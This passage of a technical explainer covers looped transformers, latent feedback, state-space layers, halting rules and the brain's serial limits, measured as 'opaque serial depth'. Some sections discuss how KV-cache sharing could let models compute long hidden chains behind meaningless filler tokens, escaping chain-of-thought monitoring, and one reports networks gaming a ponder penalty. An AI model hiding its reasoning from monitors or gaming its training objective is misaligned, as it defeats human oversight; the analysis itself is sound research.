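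Redwood Research therefore recommends tracking unwritten ability alongside depth, because each covers a weakness of the other. Developers can calculate depth before they train a model, but they can measure ability only afterwards, and the result depends on the tasks and the prompt they choose. The prompt can make a large difference. With no worked examples in the prompt, Opus 4.5 correctly answered 64.7% of the questions about the sum of two facts, and repeating the question five times raised that to 84.7%. A low score may therefore only mean that nobody has yet found a prompt that brings out the model's ability.

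## Looping layers and feeding internal states back

Written reasoning lengthens a transformer's chain of computation, but each token carries only about 17 bits back to the first layer, and people can read the text. Two newer designs lengthen the chain without writing text. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times at each token before it outputs anything. A feedback design passes the network's internal state on to the next token, so the chain can run through many tokens without becoming readable.

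### Several loops on one token

Looping goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which, as *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) recounts, applied a single layer repeatedly. Newer models usually loop a stack of layers. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one called Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight distinct layers. One forward pass works as follows:

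1. Two opening layers turn the text into a vector for each position.
2. The model creates a second vector for each position, the state, and fills it with random numbers.
3. A matrix combines the state with the vector from step 1, and a block of four layers updates the result. The model repeats this step r times with the same weights.
4. Two closing layers turn the final state into scores for the next token.

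The pass therefore runs through 2 + 4r + 2 layers in a row, or 132 at the training average of 32 loops. By Redwood Research's formula, 132 layers of Huginn's width have a depth of about 10,700 on a text of 4,096 tokens, and the combining matrices add roughly 450. The same eight layers run once would have a depth of about 650. According to *LoopKV* (2026), another looped model, Ouro-1.4B, runs its whole stack of 24 layers four times, which makes 96 layers.

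A longer text adds almost nothing to these figures. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that, in the standard design, a layer in its third loop reads only the keys and values that the same layer stored in its third loop at earlier tokens. Huginn's grid of layers and positions has 132 rows instead of eight, but information still moves up a row whenever it moves to the right.

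Looping also lets a network search with fewer weights, because it can learn one evaluation routine and reuse it in every loop. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for reachability suits this design, since it repeats the same two layers and could handle larger graphs with more loops and no extra weights.

Huginn gets more accurate with more loops, up to a limit that depends on the task and the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it solved 34.8% with 32 loops and none with one loop, writing out its reasoning in both cases. Easier tasks need fewer loops. On HellaSwag, where the model picks a sensible ending for an everyday description, eight loops were nearly enough for its best score. On a set of hard science questions, its accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops if the prompt had no example questions, but only after about 32 if it had 25 or more.

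### Passing the state to the next token

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced COCONUT, short for "chain of continuous thought". The model can switch from writing text to a latent mode, in which it uses the vector from its last layer as the input at the next position instead of choosing a token. Suppose a 60-layer model takes six latent steps before answering. The first latent vector has passed through 60 layers, the sixth through 360, and the answer through 420, and the model has written no readable text during those six steps.

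To train such a model, developers start with written solutions and gradually replace the steps with latent ones. Training optimizes each latent vector only to help predict the remaining reasoning, not to encode the sentence it replaces, so the vector may have no close translation into words.

The full-bandwidth transformer keeps writing ordinary text while it feeds its state back. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine the last layer's vector h from the previous position with the vector e of the token just written. The next input is

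(W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e),

where W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number. The written token thus controls how much of each part of the state gets through. This adds less than 1% to the work of writing a token. If the model narrowly preferred "left" to "right", the first layer at the next position can now take the runner-up into account.

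Wang and colleagues point out that feedback doesn't change how the total depth of generation grows, because each written token already adds a full pass to the chain. But the feedback path bypasses the readable tokens, so the opaque serial depth rises from 60 layers to 60,000 for a 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens, though each token still takes 60 layers.

Wang and colleagues' models probably use very little of this depth. They tested whether a few parallel passes could reproduce text that a one-billion-parameter model had written with feedback. After each pass over the whole text, they moved the final vectors one position to the right, combined them with the tokens and ran the network again. With three passes, feedback can carry information across only two tokens, yet the predictions matched the original model's most likely next token at 99.88% of positions. The test covered only four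 mathematics solutions, averaging 420 tokens. The model had also never trained with more than three passes, so it had little chance to learn longer hidden chains.

Feedback still helped. After instruction tuning, a model trained on 400 billion tokens solved 70.7% of GSM8K problems with feedback and 68.1% without it, using the same weights. Before that tuning, feedback often shortened the model's written reasoning, perhaps because the state carried results that the model otherwise had to write down. This effect was weaker after tuning on solutions written by ordinary models.

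In related work, *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) inserts extra latent steps between written tokens. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) lets each part of the network read the previous token's final state and the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward stages at that token.

### Why state-space layers add little depth

State-space layers, such as those in Mamba, and other linear recurrent layers also carry a state from token to token. They seem to add one step per token, but most of them can avoid the long chain. At token t, such a layer updates its state h by the rule

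h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + b_t,

where the matrix A_t and the vector b_t depend on the layer's input at that token and not on the state. Two updates in a row give

h_2 = A_2 A_1 h_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2),

which is again one matrix times the old state plus one vector. A computer can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, just as the clerks added their numbers. A million tokens take about 20 rounds.

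In Mamba, A_t is diagonal, so it only multiplies each number in the state by its own factor. Multiplying by 2 and then 3 gives the same result as multiplying by 3 and then 2, whereas the order of two shuffles usually matters. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that a fixed number of such layers can solve only problems in TC0, the same limit as transformers. If TC0 ≠ NC1, these layers can't track five objects through arbitrarily long lists of shuffles.

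With other matrices, a single layer can track shuffles of five objects. Each shuffle corresponds to a 5 × 5 matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and 0s elsewhere, so a layer that can use any such matrix can track them all. DeltaNet, another linear recurrent design, uses matrices of the form I − βkkᵀ, where I leaves the state unchanged and k is a vector of length 1. If β is at most 1, the matrix can weaken or erase one component of the state. If β can reach 2, the matrix can also swap two entries. For example, k = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2 swaps the first two when β = 2. Any shuffle of five objects takes at most four swaps, so a layer that applies four such matrices per token can also track every shuffle.

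Even these more capable layers don't need a long chain of steps, because their updates can still be merged in pairs. The chain grows with every token only if the updates can't be merged, as in h_t = tanh(W h_(t−1) + x_t), which applies the nonlinear function tanh at each step. Nobody knows a general way to combine two such updates into one of the same size. Older recurrent networks, including the LSTM, use updates of this kind, and they are slow to train because the computer has to process the tokens one after another.

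### When early loops read late results

A looped transformer normally stores separate keys and values for every loop. In Ouro-1.4B, these take 768 KiB of memory per token, or 24 GiB for 32,768 tokens. Engineers can save most of this memory by keeping only the last loop's keys and values and using them in every loop at later tokens. But the first loop at a new token then uses results that have already been through all the loops at the previous token, so the serial depth grows with every token the model writes.

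A LessWrong post from September 2026, *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, describes a case with ten loops and five slots for stored keys and values. The sixth loop overwrites the first loop's slot, so at the next token the first loop reads the sixth loop's result. The chain of serial steps can therefore grow by five loops with each token. If Huginn kept only the results of its 32nd loop, each token could add 31 loops of four layers. Over 1,000 tokens, the chain would reach about 124,000 layers instead of 132. The written tokens could be meaningless filler, since the results would pass through the stored keys and values.

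Geiping and colleagues had noticed that sharing stored keys and values between loops makes the computation deeper than the number of loops. They tested sharing on Huginn, which had not been trained with it, and found no loss of quality in a conversation test with only four storage slots. The post applies the argument to GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI has not disclosed how that model stores keys and values.

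*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains when sharing works. As a model loops, its states may approach a fixed point, which another loop would leave unchanged. Huginn's states do this, so sharing barely affects its score on GSM8K, but Ouro's do not, and sharing makes its score collapse. In a model that Huang and colleagues trained with exactly five loops, sharing cut the GSM8K score from 50.6% to 21.2%. Sharing did much less harm to models trained with varying numbers of loops.

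They also prove that separate and shared storage eventually lead to the same state if the states of earlier tokens converge and each loop shrinks any difference in the current token's state by at least a fixed factor. This doesn't answer the post, because the theorem describes the result after unlimited loops, and the two methods can need very different numbers of loops to approach it. With a limited number of loops, the long chain could still produce something that the short one doesn't.

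Suppose a network has to keep a running total of the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2. In each loop, every token adds its own number to the previous token's total from one loop earlier.

| Loop | Token 3 | Token 1 | Token 4 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 |

With separate storage, four tokens need four loops, and 1,000 tokens would need 1,000. With shared storage, each token reads the previous token's finished total, so one loop per token is enough. Both methods reach the same fixed point given enough loops, but a model limited to five loops reaches it on a long text only with shared storage. A real network can add numbers faster, but the same difference would appear in computations whose steps have no shortcut.

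The post is therefore right about what shared storage makes possible, but the measurements suggest that current models hardly depend on it for ordinary text. At five loops, sharing raised the perplexity of suitably trained models by at most 0.85%, so the longer chain did not help them predict better. Their training did little to teach them to use it, because they processed all of a text's tokens at once and every loop read results from the same loop at earlier tokens. *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026) describes the same difference between training and use. Software also usually processes a prompt's tokens in parallel, so the long chain forms mainly while the model writes.

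A developer could remove this obstacle by training the model with shared storage. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) notes that such storage may need special training to preserve accuracy. Reinforcement learning on answers generated with shared storage could also reward a model for using the longer chain.

### Sokoban agents that use extra steps

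The clearest evidence that recurrence helps a network learn to search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play it by trial and error, without giving it a search algorithm or a model of the rules. The network has three layers, each with a state laid out like the board. It loops through all three layers three times before each move and feeds its state back in for the next move, so it performs nine layer updates in a row per move and 90 over ten moves.

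When Guez and colleagues made the trained network wait for a few steps at the start of a level, it solved more puzzles. The weights and puzzles were the same, so the gain came from the additional computation. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban*, found that a similar network often walked in circles at the start of a level, although every step reduced its reward. It circled less often when they gave it extra steps to compute, which suggests that it had learned to use these moves as time to plan.

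In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside the agent's network. They trained probes to read, for each square, how the agent expected to move and push boxes there. The probes revealed planned routes that the network extended and corrected over successive steps, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When they altered these plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. During training, the plans emerged at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra steps.

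This is stronger evidence of search than the studies of Leela, because researchers could watch the plan develop and measure how much extra steps helped. It doesn't show that looped language models search too. The Sokoban network's state has the shape of the board, which makes extending a route to a neighbouring square easy to learn, and the network trained only on puzzles that reward planning. Huginn also improves with more loops, but any calculation that needs many steps could explain that.

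### Whether looping is worth the computation

A looped model usually beats a standard model with the same number of parameters, but it also uses more computation. After 180 billion training tokens, the looped model Huginn, which passed each prediction through 132 layers, solved 9.0% of GSM8K problems. A version that ran its central block only once, for a total of eight layers, solved 1.8%. According to *LoopMTP* (2026), running a stack three to nine times takes 2.5 to 7 times as many operations as running it once.

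In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a looped model should be compared with a standard model trained with the same amount of compute. They would compare a 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model that uses four loops with a standard model of 10.4 billion parameters. Multiplying parameters by loops in the same way gives 112 billion for Huginn, which is too high because only 1.5 billion of its parameters are in the loop. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took close to the compute needed to train a 32-billion-parameter model.

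Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, held both depth and operations per token nearly constant. Each of their networks has 20 layers in a row. The standard network has 20 distinct layers, while one looped version runs a block of four layers four times between two opening and two closing layers. From 116 training runs they estimated that a looped model predicts text as well as a standard one with

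N_once + r^0.46 × N_loop

parameters, where N_once counts the parameters used once, N_loop those in the loop, and r the number of loops. Four loops therefore make a block worth about 1.9 separate blocks, although it does the work of four. A looped model with 410 million parameters matched a standard one with 580 million but cost as much to train as one with a billion.

These networks are all equally deep, so the result measures what is lost by sharing weights. Huang and colleagues compared three networks that help show the value of greater depth, which is a separate question. All three were trained on the same number of tokens, and the looped one has 1.6 billion parameters.

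| Network | Layers in a row | Distinct layers | GSM8K | Average of seven other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 4 | 7.2% | 51.1% |
| Looped | 12 | 4 | 47.9% | 60.0% |
| Standard | 12 | 12 | 48.8% | 61.5% |

Running four layers three times improved performance on mathematics nearly as much as adding eight distinct layers. It also took 2.7 times as much training computation as running the four layers once, so the table doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of extra computation. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on mathematics between looped and standard networks of equal depth, though their models were much smaller.

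Looping works better in mixture-of-experts models, because a token can go to different experts in each loop and so be processed by different weights. Gao and colleagues started from a standard 48-layer model, halved the number of layers and ran each one twice. This reduced the memory needed for training, which let the hardware work more efficiently. They used the time saved to train a wider model with 27 layers, each run twice, giving a depth of 54 layers, only slightly more than the original 48. This model outperformed the standard one with the same measured training time, but it performed about 1.42 times as many operations, so the advantage depends partly on the hardware.

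In *Looping Beyond Twice*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) instead compared models that use about the same number of operations. They found that looped models tend to use the same experts in every loop, so their design, LOOM, gives each loop its own mechanism for selecting experts. In a 700-million-parameter model, five loops worked best, lowering perplexity from 18.36 to 16.54. Average accuracy on other tests rose only from 38.8% to 39.5%. LOOM also changes how the network carries information between layers, which may account for part of the gain.

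*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, Meta, 2026) compares a looped model with a standard one about twice its size, both trained with the same amount of computation. With five loops, the looped model did about as well on two reasoning tests but averaged 46.9% across all 14 tests, against 50.2% for the larger model. The gap was widest on factual recall, and the looped model needed 1.8 times as much computation to run. The paper also predicts that each additional loop helps less than the one before. For one fixed training budget, it predicts that the best design uses two loops if the weights must fit in 3 GB of memory, and no looping if they can take up 10 GB.

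Looping thus helps most clearly when memory is scarce or the task needs reasoning more than stored facts. When developers can use more distinct weights, these usually improve text prediction more than looping does. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise found that standard expert models improved fastest with scale, followed by looped expert models, standard models without experts, and looped models without experts. *CHASE* (2026) also found that deeper standard networks predicted text best for the same number of operations, though looped ones sometimes did better on other tests.

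### What makes recurrence hard to train

During training, the computer works backwards through the network to find out how each weight affected the error. This requires storing intermediate results from every loop. In a 350-million-parameter version of LOOM, increasing the loops from three to 12 raised peak memory from 12.5 to 19.3 GiB. He and colleagues avoided this by training on segments of at most three loops, which kept memory near 12.6 GiB and cut the training time at 12 loops from 26.1 to 12.6 hours.

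Geiping and colleagues followed errors back through only the last eight loops, which saves computation but can make the loops less useful. When Schwethelm and colleagues tried a similar method, the exponent in their formula fell from 0.45 to 0.38, probably because the early loops received a poor training signal. Prediction still improved overall, because the saved computation let them train on more text.

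Training can also fail to make the loops useful. In Huginn's first large training run, the states at different positions became nearly identical, so they no longer identified the token being processed. In the second, the model learned not to use the state from the previous loop, and its predictions were no better after 32 loops than after one. The third run succeeded after Geiping and colleagues changed the normalisation and lowered the learning rate.

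Feedback between tokens also makes training hard to parallelize. A standard transformer can train on every position of a text at once, because no layer needs a later layer's result from an earlier position. With feedback, position 1,000 needs the final state from position 999, so exact training would have to process the text one token at a time. Wang and colleagues approximated exact training with a few parallel passes, and used ordinary training for most of the run. This increased training compute by 28% to 50%. When they trained with at most two passes, the feedback became unstable if it ran for longer than in training, but using three passes in 3% of the batches prevented this.

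Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder, because developers often need to calculate how likely a new version of a model is to write an answer that an older version produced. A standard transformer can do this for the whole answer in one parallel pass, but with a feedback model, developers would have to recompute the hidden states token by token or use an approximation.

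## Letting the network decide how long to compute

A looped model can run the same number of loops on every token, or a halting rule can set the number for each token. Stopping early on easy tokens saves computation, but it doesn't let the network search further on hard ones. If the maximum is four loops, the hardest token still gets four. The network can search further only if it can run more loops than it did in training and the extra loops perform useful computation.

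### Two ways to learn when to stop

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced the first widely used halting rule, known as ACT. After each step n, a small halting unit computes a score hₙ between 0 and 1 from the network's state. The network stops at the first step N where the scores so far add up to at least 0.99. Its output is an average of the outputs from all the steps, weighted by their scores, except that the last step's weight is the remainder R needed to bring the total to 1.

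Without a price on time, the network would tend to compute for as long as possible. Training therefore adds a ponder cost of N + R:

loss = error of the averaged output + τ(N + R),

where τ is the price of a step. Because N changes only in jumps, gradient descent can't reduce it directly. It reduces R instead, by raising the earlier scores, until their sum passes 0.99 one step sooner.

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, treat the score as a probability. If the network has not stopped before step n, it stops there with probability λₙ, so the overall probability of stopping at step n is

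pₙ = λₙ(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ₋₁).

In use, the network makes a random draw at each step and gives only the answer from the step where it stops. The loss is

loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + β KL(p ‖ p_G),

where Lₙ is the error of the answer at step n. The KL term measures how far the stopping probabilities are from p_G, a fixed distribution that favours early stops, and β sets its weight.

Suppose both methods produce the same four scores, and four steps is the maximum.

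| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| ACT: running total | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| ACT: weight in the output | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| PonderNet: probability of stopping here | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.252 | 0.378 |
| Error of this step's answer | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

ACT stops at step 4 with a ponder cost of 4.2, which adds 0.042 to the loss if τ is 0.01. PonderNet stops after 2.9 steps on average, and its weighted error is 0.67. If the prior p_G gives the four steps probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the KL term is 0.45. With β = 0.1, the loss is then 0.67 + 0.1 × 0.45, or about 0.72.

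Graves also tried penalizing the expected number of steps, but the networks learned to keep that number low without stopping early. They set the first score just below the threshold and the next ones at zero, which put nearly all the probability on step 1 while the computation continued. They then made the final vectors large enough to dominate the average despite their tiny weight. This would not work in PonderNet, which scores each step's answer separately.

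When computing the parity of up to 64 numbers, a network without ACT was wrong almost 40% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. With ACT and a low enough time penalty τ, the average error fell below 5%, but the results depended heavily on τ. PonderNet was less sensitive to its settings. For example, when p_G favoured about ten steps, the network still used only about three.

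### Choosing a depth for each token

A standard transformer can also stop early if its developers let it predict the next token from an intermediate layer. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) describes two such early-exit methods. CALM (2022) can stop when the model is confident enough in its prediction or when its internal state has nearly stopped changing. PABEE (2020) stops when the predictions from several layers in a row agree.

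Looped models vary the number of loops they run rather than the layer at which they stop. Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) uses small networks called routers to assign each token a number of loops, within a budget fixed in training. Ouro has an exit gate like PonderNet's, and stops at the first loop where the total probability of having stopped reaches a threshold. According to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, such a gate tends to put all its probability on the last loop. The training loss therefore rewards spreading the probability out, which is equivalent to using a p_G that gives every loop the same probability. Huginn needs no gate, because it can stop when another loop barely changes its prediction.

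Opaque serial depth depends on the maximum number of layers or loops a model can use, not the average. A model that averages two loops per token but may use up to eight can carry out a chain of computation eight loops long on tokens that require it.

### Running longer than in training

To see whether PonderNet could handle harder inputs than it had trained on, Banino and colleagues trained it to find the parity of up to 48 numbers and tested it on 49 to 96. It was almost perfect and used about five steps, nearly twice as many as on the easier parity task. ACT did no better than chance. Five steps is still a small number, though, and parity doesn't require search.

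In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that recurrent networks trained on easy mazes and similar puzzles could solve harder ones by running for more steps (as recounted by Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026, in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*). In 2022, Bansal and colleagues found that accuracy fell if such networks ran for too long, a problem they called overthinking.

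Small recursive models revived this approach in 2025. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), with 27 million parameters, solved 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard 9 × 9 puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), with only 7 million, solved 74.7%. Two other 7-million-parameter models did better in 2026. FPRM reached 94.2% by damping its updates so that its state settles, and Li and colleagues' InfiLoop reached 97.9% in October.

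The 97.9% result is for the complete InfiLoop system. In a separate study, Li and colleagues varied only how long the trained model ran, measured in layers executed. Training had used 504 layers per puzzle.

| Layers executed | Puzzles solved by InfiLoop |
|---|---|
| 936 | 86.5% |
| 1,872 | 90.9% |
| 3,744 | 92.4% |
| 24,960 | 92.74% |

Nearly all of the model's gain came by seven times its training depth. It still improved at about 50 times, but the last 21,000 layers added just a third of a percentage point.

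This is good evidence that a network can use far more serial steps than it used in training. It is weaker evidence about language models, because InfiLoop was trained on one kind of puzzle and revises all 81 cells of the board in every loop. A high score also doesn't show that InfiLoop compares alternatives, since a solver can fill in many Sudoku cells by elimination alone.

### How extra loops undo correct work

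In most looped models, each loop's output replaces the previous state, so a bad update can erase a good intermediate result. Li and colleagues observed this in a version of TRM whose accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers and fell to 58.1% by 1,872. In the second half of that run, the model changed 20.9% of its correct entries to a wrong digit at least once. For 19.7% of the puzzles it solved, it lost the correct solution within 36 updates of finding it. A TRM trained with its original recipe solved 83.65% of puzzles at 24,960 layers, so the damage depends partly on training.

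Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, worked out exactly how extra loops do harm in a simplified network that decides which nodes of a graph are connected. Each loop triples the number of steps over which information has spread. After t loops, the network has also multiplied the part of its output that tells separate groups of nodes apart by

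γ^((3^t − 1)/2).

Training makes γ slightly less than 1, because shrinking this part reduces the error from information that hasn't finished spreading at the training depth. The shrinkage is harmless at that depth, but it compounds with more loops. If γ is 0.999, the factor is 0.99 after three loops, 0.69 after six and 0.04 after eight. By then all pairs of nodes look nearly alike, and the network predicts connections that don't exist.

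More loops therefore help only within a limited range. Yang and colleagues trained a network with three loops on paths of four nodes. On paths of 16 nodes, it classified every pair correctly with six loops but made mistakes with fewer or more. Training with more loops brings γ closer to 1 and widens the range.

Other models show the same pattern. *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) found that, when a Sudoku model filled in the board over five rounds, running somewhat more loops than in training improved its results, but running far more made them worse. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example from ordinary text, in which the model predicted the correct token at first and extra loops moved the prediction away from it.

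### Three remedies

One remedy for overthinking is to feed the original input back into the network at every loop. Without this, the state is the network's only record of the puzzle, and a bad update can permanently erase a clue. A network that receives the puzzle again can correct the mistake. Bansal and colleagues used this method, and Huginn uses it too.

Another remedy is to vary the number of loops during training, so that the network can't rely on stopping after a particular number. Chen, Elsdon and Goksen (2026), in *Learning from Recurrence*, combined both remedies when they added loops to an existing language model with about a billion parameters. They drew the number of loops at random for each training step, with an average that rose to four. The model solved 40.86% of GSM8K problems with one loop and 56.18% with four. Yet its most likely next token stayed the same over all four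 loops at 95.6% of positions. The extra loops mostly adjusted the probabilities of tokens that already ranked high, but they occasionally changed the top token, which was enough to alter the written solution. The test used depths within the range seen in training, so it doesn't show that the model could go much deeper.

InfiLoop changes how each loop passes its result to the next. It treats the loop's output as a proposal and moves only part of the way towards it:

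new state = old state + a × (proposal − old state).

A small learned scorer rates each proposal. The value of a, which lies between 0 and 1, is larger when the new proposal scores well compared with earlier ones. While a puzzle was unsolved, a averaged about 0.40. It jumped to 0.91 at the update that completed the solution, then fell to 0.56, the value it would have if all proposals scored equally. The state hardly changed after that, because new proposals matched it. Every puzzle InfiLoop solved stayed solved for at least 36 more updates.

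The scorer received no information about whether a board was correct, but its median score was 7.25 for correct boards and 2.75 for boards with 20 wrong cells. A model trained without the scorer solved 84.1% of puzzles at 1,872 layers, compared with 90.9% for the model trained with it. InfiLoop therefore performs two parts of internal search inside its activations, generating candidates and evaluating them. But it keeps only one blended state and can't go back to an earlier candidate as a textbook search can.

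### Does halting follow difficulty?

The evidence from language models is mixed. According to *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026), most tokens in Ouro stop at the second or third loop, depending on the threshold, and usually at about the same depth as their neighbours. This suggests that the gate doesn't closely track the difficulty of each token. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) found that in Ouro and two other looped models, the top choice for 76% to 89% of answer tokens was already final after the first loop. Ouro's gate didn't stop the computation until several loops later.

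Gates do respond to difficulty when difficulty is easy to define. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, trained small models on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations, and the gates gave longer expressions more loops. But a model without a gate that stopped once its confidence was high needed only 1.4 loops on average to reach 95% accuracy, while the best comparable model with a gate needed 2.8. Popescu and colleagues attribute the difference to training, where the gate's probabilities also determine how much each loop learns from its errors. A loop that the gate rarely chooses gets little training and may never produce a usable answer.

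On Ouro, simple rules based on confidence or on changes in the state did about as well as the gate. They were more accurate in five of twelve comparisons and used fewer loops in seven. Pagadala shows that such rankings can depend on how thresholds are chosen. A separately trained stopping rule saved more computation than Ouro's gate when the choice allowed for sampling error, and less when it did not.

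Difficulty may also be a poor guide to how long the network should compute. A token can be hard to predict because the text gives no clue to it, and then more computation won't help. When Graves applied ACT to Wikipedia text, the network took more steps at the spaces between words, where the next character is hard to guess, but its predictions hardly improved.

In *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers*, You, Fu and colleagues (2026) added loops to a 1.7-billion-parameter model in two standard ways. The extra loops made predictions noticeably worse for 16% to 22% of tokens and barely changed them for another 34% to 52%. They then trained a gate to predict whether one more loop would improve the current prediction. With up to eight loops, this model averaged 42.5% on ten tests, compared with 37.7% without looping, and used 2.4 times as much computation per token as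 the unlooped model. A version that ran four loops on every token scored 40.3% and used four times as much computation as the unlooped model. A network can therefore learn fairly well when to stop if it is trained to predict whether another loop will help, though this model was still limited to eight loops.

### What variable depth costs in a batch

A low average number of loops may save little computation, because many models stop only when the total probability of stopping reaches a threshold such as 90%. In the four-step example, PonderNet stops after 2.9 steps on average, but the total is 62% after step 3, so under that rule the network would run all four steps.

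Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, found the same problem in trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Gates trained on a weighted average of the states from all loops predicted that tokens needed fewer than four of eight loops, but the models ran 7.6 to 7.9 loops per token. Scoring each loop's prediction separately, with a strong enough penalty on late stops, reduced the loops actually run to about three per token. Assigning the same loop counts to tokens at random then removed about two-fifths of the model's advantage over one that ran a fixed number of loops, so it mattered which tokens got more loops.

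Serving many users removes most of the remaining savings. Computers process requests in batches because loading a model's weights is slow and one load can serve many tokens. In the simplest arrangement, the whole batch waits for its slowest token. In one of Wu and colleagues' models, tokens needed 2.8 loops on average, but a batch of 32 needed 4.4. Ouro's tokens skipped about 10% of their loops, but a batch of 32 skipped only about 1%. Pagadala points out that the released version of Ouro saves no computation, because it runs every loop and then chooses which result to use. Developers also have a reason to keep the maximum number of loops low, since a single token that ran for 100 loops would delay the whole batch.

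*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* avoids the wait by replacing each finished token with one from another request. This works in a looped model because tokens in the first and third loops use the same weights, whereas in a standard transformer they would need different layers. Tokens that stop early leave no keys and values for the loops they skipped, so the system copies their last ones for later tokens to use. This raised Ouro's throughput to between 1.32 and 1.53 times that of running every loop. For Huginn, removing finished tokens without replacing them worked best, giving 1.30 to 1.37 times the throughput. Half of Huginn's distinct layers lie outside the loop, so bringing in a new token takes more computation.

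## The hundred-step rule and serial limits in the brain

The brain also has a limit on how many steps it can perform in a row, because neurons are slow. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued that anything a person does within a second can take at most about a hundred sequential neural steps. Feldman returned to the point in 1985, and it became known as the hundred-step rule. If recognising a face takes so few steps, perhaps powerful thinking in general needs little serial depth, but that depends on which tasks people can do quickly and which they can do only slowly.

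### A hundred steps in half a second

Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) estimated in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* how many steps in a row the brain can take during a quick task. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds (ms) to respond to its inputs, so at 5 ms per step, half a second allows 500 ÷ 5 = 100 steps. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks and were much less general.

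The result depends on the time per step:

| Time available | 10 ms per step | 5 ms per step | 1 ms per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 15 | 30 | 150 |
| Half a second | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| One hour | 360,000 | 720,000 | 3.6 million |

The argument makes several other assumptions:

- One response of one neuron counts as one step. If smaller parts of a neuron also compute, the chain could be longer.
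- The whole half second is available for thinking. In fact the eye and the muscles use some of it, so the true number of steps is lower.
- The work begins when the picture or sound arrives. Someone who knows what kind of question is coming may have done part of it already.
- Each step is simple. Feldman and colleagues estimated that one neuron can send another only a few bits in the time available, so it can't pass on a complicated structure.

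David Rumelhart, a leading figure in connectionism, concluded in *The Architecture of Mind* that the brain must rely on huge numbers of neurons working at once. Connectionism models thought with networks of simple units and led to today's neural networks. Feldman (1986) argued in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* that the brain can't work like an ordinary computer, which fetches stored instructions and carries them out one by one, because a machine like that built from neurons would be far too slow.

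The number of neurons also limits what the brain can do in parallel. Each eye sends about a million fibres to the brain. One neuron for every pair of fibres from a single eye would take about 500 billion neurons, and Feldman put the brain's total at 100 billion. The brain therefore can't replace serial steps with a separate neuron for every possibility, even for a task as simple as detecting a line between two points.

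Connectionists used the hundred-step rule against theories that describe thought as the manipulation of symbols according to rules. In lecture notes, the philosopher Ron Mallon gives two reasons why it doesn't refute them. First, the number of steps depends on how much each step does, just as printing a document can be counted as one click or as thousands of printed letters. Second, a system can manipulate symbols in parallel. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who defended the symbolic view, replied that the hundred-step rule excludes only the absurd idea that brains implement thought the way electronic computers would (quoted in Chater and Oaksford, 1990). These objections are sound, but they concern the kind of computation the brain performs and don't remove the limit on its depth.

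### How fast people see

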